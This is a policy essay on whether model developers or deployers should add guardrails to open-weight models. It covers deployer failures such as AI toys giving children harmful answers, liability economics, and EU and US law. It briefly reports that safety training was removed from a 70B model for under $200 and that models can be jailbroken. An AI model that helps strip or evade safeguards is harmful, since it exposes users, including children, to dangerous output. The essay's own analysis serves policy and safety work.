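At a conference in October 2023, Mensch compared Mistral's models to a programming language, which people can also use to write malware. He said that "responsibility for the safe distribution of AI systems lies with the application maker", Sifted reported.

A month later, when the EU was considering rules for the models behind AI applications, Mensch objected that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." In the same statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced, Mensch pointed out that although people can write malware in C, governments ban the malware and strengthen networks rather than regulate the language.

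Mistral took the same view when it launched its moderation service in 2024. It called system-level guardrails critical, described undesirable content as "very specific to a given context", and invited customers to tailor the service to their own applications.

Mensch does think model developers have some duties. He told the conference that companies like Mistral should supply tools for adding guardrails. He also expects customers to push developers towards safer models. According to TubeGraph's summary of a podcast interview, he wants regulators to pressure application makers, who would then demand models that are easier to control.

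Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, is more worried about competition. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, he argues that a model's creator can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it, any more than the maker of a web browser or a calculator can. If the law held creators liable anyway, only big companies with good lawyers could afford to build general-purpose models. His worry about lawsuits is reasonable, but it's a weak reason to skip refusal training, which several startups have done well.

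The comparison with C suits a base model better than one the developer has tuned to answer questions. Someone who wants to write malware in C has to know how to program, whereas Mistral 7B gave instructions for murder to people who simply asked.

Mensch's argument works only if what counts as harm depends on the setting and the deployer knows that setting best. The deployer must also have the means and enough reason to add safeguards, and must not be the person trying to misuse the model.

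### Who knows what could go wrong?

Many harms depend on the setting. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, points out that a model that can write marketing copy can also write phishing emails. Whether a fake news story is misinformation or satire depends on how people distribute and receive it. If a developer trained its model to avoid all such text, the model would be less useful to many legitimate users. A deployer can ban political advertisements in its own product without affecting other companies' products.

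Some risks arise only from how a company deploys a model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that model providers can't fully anticipate what will go wrong once a company connects a model to particular tools. For example, a model that is harmless in a chat window might delete customer records if a company gives it access to the database.

But the deployer may know little about the model itself. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that users best understand how they will use a system but may not know about failures already found further up the supply chain. For example, a company that put Pixtral into a homework app in early 2025 would have known that its users were children. It couldn't have learned from Mistral's model cards how Pixtral handled sexual requests about minors, because Mistral hadn't added a child-safety section.

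Mensch's argument therefore holds only if developers test their models and publish the results, even if they add no safeguards. Some people on his side of the debate accept this. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on fast.ai's website, favors regulating applications over models but also supports disclosure rules so that people who use a model have the information they need.

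### What deployers do in practice

Nobody seems to have published a good survey of how many companies turn on guardrails when they build on open-weight models. Most of the evidence comes from products that went wrong and from scans of servers left open to the internet.

Basic testing, at least, is cheap. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a tutorial for the software company Red Hat, explains how to use a free scanner that looks for weaknesses in a model and runs on hardware a team already owns. It begins with an imaginary team that has already shipped a chatbot based on an open-weight model when the security staff ask whether anyone has checked if it can be jailbroken. The team has to look the word up. Red Hat presumably expects some readers to recognise the situation.

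AI toys are a tougher test of the argument, because a toymaker almost certainly knows who its users are. Companies market toys with built-in chatbots for ages 3 to 12, and the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund bought four of them. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reported that some of the companies had clearly added guardrails, but that these varied in quality and could "break down entirely". Some toys gave advice on where a child could find matches or knives. One discussed sexual topics at length and brought up ideas that the testers hadn't mentioned.

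The toymaker FoloToy sold a teddy bear called Kumma that ran on an OpenAI model. After PIRG published its findings about the bear, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). A developer can't suspend a company this way once the company has downloaded the model's weights.

Four toys are too few to show how often deployers fail. Still, FoloToy knew its users, had a reputation to lose, and was using a model from a company that trains its models to refuse harmful requests. With a lightly moderated model, it would presumably have had even more harmful responses to catch.

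PIRG's staff later signed up as developers with five large AI companies. Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that only Anthropic asked what they planned to build or whether it was for minors. The staff built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes each time. OpenAI had previously said that it was up to toymakers to "keep minors safe". This is close to Mensch's position, but OpenAI also runs classifiers on its service and punishes developers who break its rules. RJ Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, accused AI companies of "leaving child safety up to unvetted third parties and walking away".

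After the ban, FoloToy still claimed to offer an OpenAI model, but OpenAI said FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore suggests that FoloToy might have lied, opened a new account under another name, or switched to one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

The scans cover far more deployers but provide less information about each one. More than a third of the exposed servers that SentinelLABS and Censys found appeared only once in 293 days of scanning, and about 23,000 servers produced most of the activity. Operators who kept the default setting, which keeps servers private, don't appear in the data, so deployers as a group probably look more careless than they are.

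The researchers could read the system prompts of about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harmful activity, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). The other 92.5% weren't necessarily protected, because a harmless prompt may still contain no safety instruction. The published results don't include the number of servers that had a moderation filter, which would be the most useful figure for this argument.

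Even the number of servers is uncertain. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) counted 4,234 exposed servers running llama.cpp, a free program for hosting models, on 20 April 2025. The security company UpGuard found only about 400 at any one time in March. The larger count comes from an internet search engine's records, so some of those servers may already have been offline.

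UpGuard (2025) could read the latest prompts on 117 of the servers it studied. Fifty showed a stock question for testing models, and 44 showed nothing. Most of these deployers were apparently hobbyists trying out software, and it seems unrealistic to expect them to design a moderation system.

### When the deployer is the user

Three of the servers UpGuard studied were running long sexual role-plays. UpGuard watched two of them for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages from 108 scenarios. Five of the scenarios involved fictional children, some as young as seven. It isn't clear whether the operators wrote these prompts themselves or ran a service for others, or whether anyone had removed refusals from the models, but in any of these cases the deployer wasn't preventing the harm.

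The table compares two ordinary products with a private user who runs a downloaded model.

| Does the deployer... | Hospital's medical chatbot | Children's homework app | Private user |
|---|---|---|---|
| know the setting? | Yes | Yes | Yes, and nobody else does |
| have the means to add safeguards? | Usually | Perhaps not, in a small company | Yes, free filters exist |
| have a reason to add them? | Yes, patients could get hurt | Yes, though parents may never see a bad answer | Not if they want harmful answers |
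| differ from the person misusing the model? | Usually | Yes | No |

A hospital fits Mensch's argument best. A pharmacist may need to know how much of a drug is fatal, while a patient in distress shouldn't get the same answer. The hospital can give staff and patients different settings, but the model's developer can't tell them apart. A homework app fits less well, because a small company may know exactly what it wants to block and still block it badly.

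When the deployer is a private user who wants harmful material, the argument amounts to asking that user to block their own requests. Mensch would presumably reply that the law should punish the user, just as it bans malware. Curl and Rozenshtein also lean towards holding end users responsible for deliberate misuse, but warn that this requires a defendant the authorities can identify and reach. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the networks behind 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method, and notes that security teams often can't trace the owner.

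### The case for doing the work once

A popular open-weight model may end up in thousands of products. If the developer trains it well, all of them benefit, and thousands of deployers don't each have to solve the same problem separately. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the model provider can prevent an agent from generating prohibited content more reliably than many downstream companies can with overlapping safeguards. Some measures are also available only to the developer, such as keeping dangerous biology texts out of the pretraining data.

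How much duplication this would save depends on how well general safety training suits each product. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, offers a way to think about this with an economic model in which one provider sells access to several competing companies. The companies might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for additional safety training, and the amount of useful safety data behind each agency's chatbot is:

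k + n^ρ

Here k is the number of examples the agency collects itself, n is the number the provider collects, and ρ (between 0 and 1) measures how well the provider's examples carry over to the agency's work. If ρ is 0.5, then 10,000 of the provider's examples are as useful as 100 of an agency's own. With 500 agencies, the provider's 10,000 examples save them from collecting 50,000 in total, but with 50 agencies they would save only 5,000, and the agencies might as well collect their own.

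Tsoy finds that the provider may still spend too little, because it bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose ρ is 0.5 again, and the provider and each agency bargain as equals over a flat subscription fee. As long as the agencies do some safety training, Tsoy's equations imply that the provider collects only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry as a whole.

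The model also supports Mensch in one respect. Competing companies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because they lose business after an accident. But this applies only to accidents that hurt the deployer. A company might lose nothing, for example, if its writing tool helps someone harass a stranger.

Tsoy leaves open-weight models and catastrophic risks out of the analysis. In Tsoy's model, the provider profits from safety by charging more for a safer product, which is much like the customer pressure Mensch expects. Open weights probably weaken this incentive, because a startup that gives its weights away can't charge downloaders more. It might still care about its reputation or its paid service, so some pressure would remain.

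### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Economists and lawyers usually advise assigning responsibility for a harm to whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost, known as the "cheapest cost avoider" or least-cost avoider. That cost has to include any loss of legitimate uses caused by the safeguard.

The answer can differ between harms, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 500 products use the same model. The developer can train the model to refuse one kind of request for $200,000, or each deployer can add an equally good filter for $2,000. Every product needs to block CSEM. Only 200 need to block hate speech, and 100 others, such as tools for novelists and historians, would each lose $5,000 in value if the model refused to write it.

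| Harm | Cost if the developer acts | Cost if the deployers act |
|---|---|---|
| CSEM | $200,000 | 500 × $2,000 = $1,000,000 |
| Hate speech | $200,000 + 100 × $5,000 = $700,000 | 200 × $2,000 = $400,000 |

The developer can prevent child sexual exploitation material (CSEM) at the lowest overall cost, which makes it the "cheapest cost avoider" for that harm. The deployers are the cheapest cost avoiders for hate speech, even though the training and the filters cost the same in both cases.

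Scholars disagree about who is usually the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites several studies that point to developers, especially when a model acts with little supervision or the developer knows much more about it than the operator does. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concludes that a brokerage firm using a general-purpose model is better placed than the model's developer to prevent violations of securities law.

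They may both be right, since a brokerage has compliance staff and knows its industry's rules. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system is in a much weaker position. Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, warns that the person closest to an injury often looks like the cheapest cost avoider but has no real control over the risk. Segal would put liability on whoever can best observe and manage the risk across the whole system.

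Open weights give a deployer more control than a closed service does, because the deployer can retrain the model. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) argues that a company that adapts an open model for a specific purpose should be the first to bear liability. This seems fair for a bank with an engineering team, but less so for a three-person startup that changes only the branding and the system prompt.

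Deployers are usually best placed to limit hate speech because the right limit depends on how the model is used. A content-moderation team, for example, needs a model that can discuss slurs, which a bank doesn't need in its chatbot. The developer can make deployers' job much easier by training the model to follow their instructions reliably. Neither developers nor deployers can do much about a private user who runs the model on a laptop to write hateful posts, but the website where the posts appear can remove them.

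The developer should act first against child sexual abuse material. Curl and Rozenshtein treat this material as harmful in any context, so training a model to refuse requests for it blocks almost no legitimate uses. Child protection workers need software that recognises such material, but a classifier can do that without generating any. Deployers still need an output filter for whatever the model fails to refuse. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that it may be appropriate to hold every company in the chain jointly liable, so that each has a reason to prevent it.

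A careful deployer could stop a curious amateur from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but has little influence over the most dangerous people, who can avoid any filtered product and run the weights themselves. The developer decides what goes into the pretraining data, how to test the model's abilities and whether to release it. *Deep Ignorance* showed that filtering the data can also take little compute.

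Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, adds the condition that the responsible party should be the cheapest *deterrable* cost avoider. Logue is thinking of consumers, who often don't respond to the threat of liability. The point applies even more strongly to terrorists, so whatever a court might order them to pay, the incentives that matter are those of the companies and governments that could have stopped them.

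### Ways to share the job

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on the legal economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accidents, warns that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party the rules exempt from responsibility will tend to invest too little in preventing it. If deployers carry all the responsibility, developers have less reason to look for problems like Pixtral's.

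In 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* found that the division of responsibility between developers and users of open models was unclear, with no established norms. People have since proposed several ways to divide it, and most give developers more responsibility than Mensch would.

Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Center on AI Governance, told Reuters that AI labs aren't responsible for every misuse of an open model, but should anticipate foreseeable harms, document the risks and provide tools and guidance. Microsoft's Ram Shankar Siva Kumar said the company assesses its open models before release for risks from self-hosting and exposure to the internet. Meta declined to discuss developers' responsibilities and pointed to its safety tools and its guide to responsible use.

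A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee argued that governments have to regulate the model itself for some of the most extreme risks, because nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose system. The witness said other risks call for rules on applications (openparliament.ca). The cheapest-cost-avoider analysis suggests a similar division for CBRN and hate speech.

Another option is for the developer to ship safe defaults that a deployer can switch off. The developer would train the model to be cautious by default about subjects such as violence, sex and hate speech, and less cautious when a deployer's system prompt allowed it. A company that makes software for crime novelists would add one line to its system prompt. Deployers could not switch off the refusals for CSEM and serious help with weapons. Cohere's safety modes already work somewhat like this, and so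 does the filter that Microsoft's customers can turn off for many hosted models.

The benefit of turning safeguards on by default comes from companies that never change the settings. If 1,000 small companies build on a model and only 300 of them ever change a safety setting, at least 700 will have the safeguards if they are on by default, compared with at most 300 if they are off.

Switchable defaults have drawbacks. Some deployers won't discover the switch and will put up with needless refusals or choose a different model. A private user can add the same line as the company that makes software for novelists, so the switch must not unlock anything too dangerous to give a stranger. People who are willing to alter the weights can remove the permanent refusals too.

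Even so, this arrangement preserves the best part of Mensch's argument. Deployers would still decide what their products may say, and those with unusual needs could get what they want with very little work. The argument that deployers know their own products best is a good reason to let them turn safeguards on or off, but it doesn't justify leaving safeguards off by default for those who haven't thought about it.

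## Who is legally responsible when a lightly moderated model causes harm?

In the European Union, the company that offers an AI product to users is usually legally responsible for the harm the product causes, much as Mensch would want. A startup that only publishes weights has far lighter duties, and neither EU law nor US federal law requires it to train every model to refuse some requests. But the EU now bans some image generators that lack safeguards, and a new liability law may apply to startups that give models away as part of a business.

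### How the AI Act divides duties

The two key roles in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, are "provider" and "deployer". A provider develops a model or a finished AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, even for free. A deployer uses a system in its work. A firm that builds a homework app on somebody else's model is therefore the app's provider, and a school that uses the app is the deployer. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to providers that sell or release models in the EU wherever they are based, so it also covers American and Chinese startups that do so.

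Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model has four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give app makers the information they need to understand the model's abilities and limits
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

The first two duties don't apply if the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information. This exemption removes the duty that would help an app maker most. Anyone can inspect the weights, but they have to test the model to find out how often it refuses dangerous requests.

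The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must test them, including with adversarial attacks, and report serious incidents. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* explains that providers must also assess and mitigate risks such as those to safety, fundamental rights and control over the model.

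None of these duties specifically requires refusal training. Below the systemic-risk threshold, a startup can generally release a text model that refuses nothing. Above it, the provider must reduce the risks but can choose how. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which Mistral signed, lists refusal training as one option, alongside filtering training data and monitoring inputs and outputs. Under the code, safeguards should also withstand attacks such as malicious fine-tuning, but refusal training in open-weight models usually fails to do so.

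### When a modifier becomes the provider

Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) published in July, a company that modifies someone else's model can become a model provider itself. As a rule of thumb, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

A common estimate for the number of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For a model with 24 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens, that gives:

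6 × (24 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴

This is above 10²³, the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model (also reported in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*), and well below 10²⁵. A company would have to fine-tune this model on about 2.7 trillion tokens to become the provider of a new one. Fifty million tokens would be less than one 50,000th of that amount.

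The rule spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but the amount of computing used to change a model is a poor measure of how much the change affects safety. The team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 would have been far below the threshold. If that team had sold a chatbot built on the modified model, it would have been the provider of the chatbot but not of the model.

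App makers have many more duties if their product is "high-risk", such as software that screens job applicants. An ordinary chatbot usually isn't. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on what information and technical access the maker will get. Suppliers of most free open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. A startup would probably struggle to sign agreements with thousands of strangers who have downloaded its weights.

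The Commission's AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can fine a model provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model. Providers have until August 2027 to publish the training-data summary for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*.

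### The ban on nudification and child abuse material

The EU comes closest to requiring guardrails in a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent.

A provider breaks the ban if the system is meant to produce this material. It also breaks the ban if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material from the system "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider hasn't put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. The European Union lists refusal training as one possible safeguard, along with data cleaning, prompt guardrails, content filters and abuse detection. The provider can choose among them, but the safeguards it chooses must match the state of the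 art and demonstrably reduce the risk.

In the EU, this seems to rule out the usual lightly moderated arrangement for image generators. A filter that customers have to switch on would probably not be enough, so the provider would need some protection that works by default.

A business that merely uses the generator breaks the ban only if its purpose is to make the prohibited material. An advertising agency can lawfully make ordinary pictures even if the system's provider failed to add the required safeguards. The duty to add them therefore falls on whoever puts the system on the market, often the application maker that Mensch had in mind.

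Commentators disagree about whether the ban covers private individuals. Alexandersson (2026) writes in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that it does. That looks doubtful, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Such users may still be committing a crime under national law.

It is also unclear whether the ban covers a startup that publishes only weights. The open-source exemption doesn't apply to banned practices, but the ban applies to AI systems, and weights usually need other software to become a system. Alexandersson thinks the ban may cover someone who modifies a model and supplies a finished nudification tool, but doesn't think it obviously covers someone who distributes only the weights. Lawmakers evidently considered open releases, since they mention them when explaining which corrective measures are reasonable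 after someone bypasses a safeguard.

A lot will depend on what counts as "significant technical modification". If removing a model's refusals takes one command, a regulator could argue that the modification is minor and that the provider should have planned for it. A startup could reply that altering the weights is the kind of modification lawmakers meant to exclude. The European Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

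The ban would probably not have covered what Enkrypt AI found in the Pixtral models. Those models write text, while the EU directive that defines child sexual abuse material for the ban mainly covers visual depictions and live performances. Written grooming advice may well be illegal under other laws, but the new ban doesn't clearly require a text model to refuse to give it.

Image generators alone are a large problem. In *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, Stan (2026) describes tests by a European watchdog in which seven of the nine top image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman when given a plain prompt. Only 3%, presumably of a larger group of tools, had any moderation. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) found that about one in six women in the European Parliament appeared in or were associated with sexual deepfakes. They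 want the EU rules to also cover misuse of open-weight models.

National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, and people can file complaints or go to court. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Enforcement may be uneven at first. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework.

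### Who has to pay compensation in the EU?

Fines don't compensate injured people, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive gives them a way to claim compensation. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that there was a defect or that it caused the damage.

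The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so older releases such as Pixtral mostly stay under the previous rules. It also needs national legislation. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Until a country passes its law, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive alone to sue a private company.

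The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and property damage. Consumers can also claim for lost data (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses their money. Someone cheated by a scammer who used a permissive model would therefore need a different legal claim.

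A court decides whether a product is defective by considering the safety people are entitled to expect, including in foreseeable use. Missing guardrails could therefore make a children's chatbot defective even though no law lists the guardrails it must have. A clear warning, such as the one Mistral added to its 7B release, might lower programmers' expectations, but it can't by itself make an unsafe product safe.

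The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". A volunteer who publishes a model as a hobby is clearly exempt. The case is harder for a startup that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid service. The startup can argue that it charges nothing for the download. The injured person can reply that a company with investors, sales staff and a paid version of the same model is acting commercially. The second argument seems stronger, but courts haven't yet tested it under the new directive.

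The exemption doesn't protect a company that builds the free software into a commercial product. That company is liable for defects in the whole product, including the software it downloaded.

EU lawmakers are also divided over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

### Existing US law and the proposals to change it

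The US has no general federal law on liability for AI. Injured people mostly sue under state law, either for negligence or because a product had an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a parent sued a chatbot company over a teenager's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida found the product liability claims plausible enough to proceed against the company and against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties settled before the court decided whether either company was liable.

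Under the traditional American rule, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the final product. A startup that only posts weights online does not build them into a product, so a plaintiff would have to show that the model itself was defective. That could be difficult if the startup openly sold or described the model as unmoderated.

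Some states put duties on whoever runs the product. California requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and it lets injured users sue. An operator can meet that duty with a filter even if the underlying model refuses very little.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

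The word "unintended" matters a lot for lightly moderated models. The proposal fits an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer while doing an ordinary task, but it fits much less well when a model writes a phishing email at a user's request, because the user intended that result. To cover that case, Congress would have to make clear whose intentions count.

An earlier Senate proposal, the RISE Act, would do nearly the opposite by protecting developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed information about their training data and evaluation methods. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals would stay liable for how they use AI, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. This resembles Mensch's division of labor and adds the disclosure his argument needs. But the protection wouldn't apply to non-professional use, so the maker of a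 model behind a teenager's companion app couldn't rely on it.

Congress may also change Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. It is unsettled whether it covers text that a company's own model generates. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 discussion draft would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

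### What model licences permit and disclaim

Mistral released Mistral 7B and Pixtral-12B under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, modify, sell and share the models as long as they keep the required notices. The licence does not forbid specific uses, so someone who uses Pixtral-12B to write grooming messages may commit a crime without breaking the licence.

Apache 2.0 also provides the work "as is", without warranties. Whoever downloads it is responsible for deciding whether it is suitable, and contributors aren't liable for damages unless the law requires it, for example after deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

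Pixtral-Large came with Mistral's research licence, which doesn't allow commercial use without a separate agreement, so Mistral can set conditions for business customers. The restriction also means the model doesn't count as open source under the Commission's guidelines and can't benefit from the AI Act's open-source exemption. Mistral can enforce its usage policy on its hosted services, but not on an Apache-licensed copy on someone's laptop.

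A disclaimer binds the people who accept the licence. A child using a homework app hasn't agreed to Apache 2.0, and under the Product Liability Directive, companies can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person. The disclaimer matters more between businesses, when an app maker has paid compensation and wants some of the money back from the model's developer.

### One case from download to injury

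Suppose a French startup releases the 24-billion-parameter text model from the earlier calculation in January 2027. The weights are free under Apache 2.0, and the startup also sells hosted access to the model. The startup warns that the model rarely refuses requests and links to a free filter. A German firm fine-tunes the model on 50 million tokens of friendly conversation and sells it as a wellbeing app under its own brand, without the filter. A user in distress tells the app about thoughts of self-harm, gets an encouraging reply and suffers a serious injury. Assume both countries have implemented the directive.

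Under the AI Act, the startup needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary, and it may have to provide more documentation if it doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption. The German firm is the provider of the app and has to tell users they are talking to an AI. It did far too little fine-tuning to count as the provider of a new model. Neither company has a specific duty to make the model refuse requests about self-harm, though regulators could investigate whether the app manipulated or exploited a vulnerable person in a way the Act bans.

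The user's best claim is against the German firm under the Product Liability Directive. The firm is the app's manufacturer and should expect its users to be people in distress. It can't defend itself by blaming the downloaded model. Its decision to leave out a free filter would probably strengthen the user's case.

The user could also sue the startup as the maker of a defective component. The startup would probably argue that it supplied the weights outside commercial activity, that it never presented the model as safe for this purpose, and that the firm's fine-tuning caused the problem. An expert could test the last point by running the same conversation many times on the original and fine-tuned models. If the original usually offered help and the fine-tuned model usually encouraged self-harm, that would suggest the firm's changes were responsible. If both usually encouraged self-harm, the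 user would have a better case against the startup.

If a court found both companies liable, the user could recover the full amount from either. The firm might then try to make the startup pay a share, and the startup would rely on the Apache disclaimer.

Small changes to the facts could lead to very different results.

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The app gives bad financial advice, and the user loses only money | The directive doesn't apply, so the user needs a claim in contract or negligence |
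| The firm sells an image app that undresses people | The December ban applies to the firm, and perhaps to the startup |
| The companies and the user are all in the US | State law applies, and the startup is liable mainly if its model was itself defective |
| The user runs the original weights on a laptop | There is no app maker to sue, and the startup may be exempt |
| Someone runs the weights privately to defraud a stranger | The victim mostly has a claim against the fraudster, if anyone can find them |
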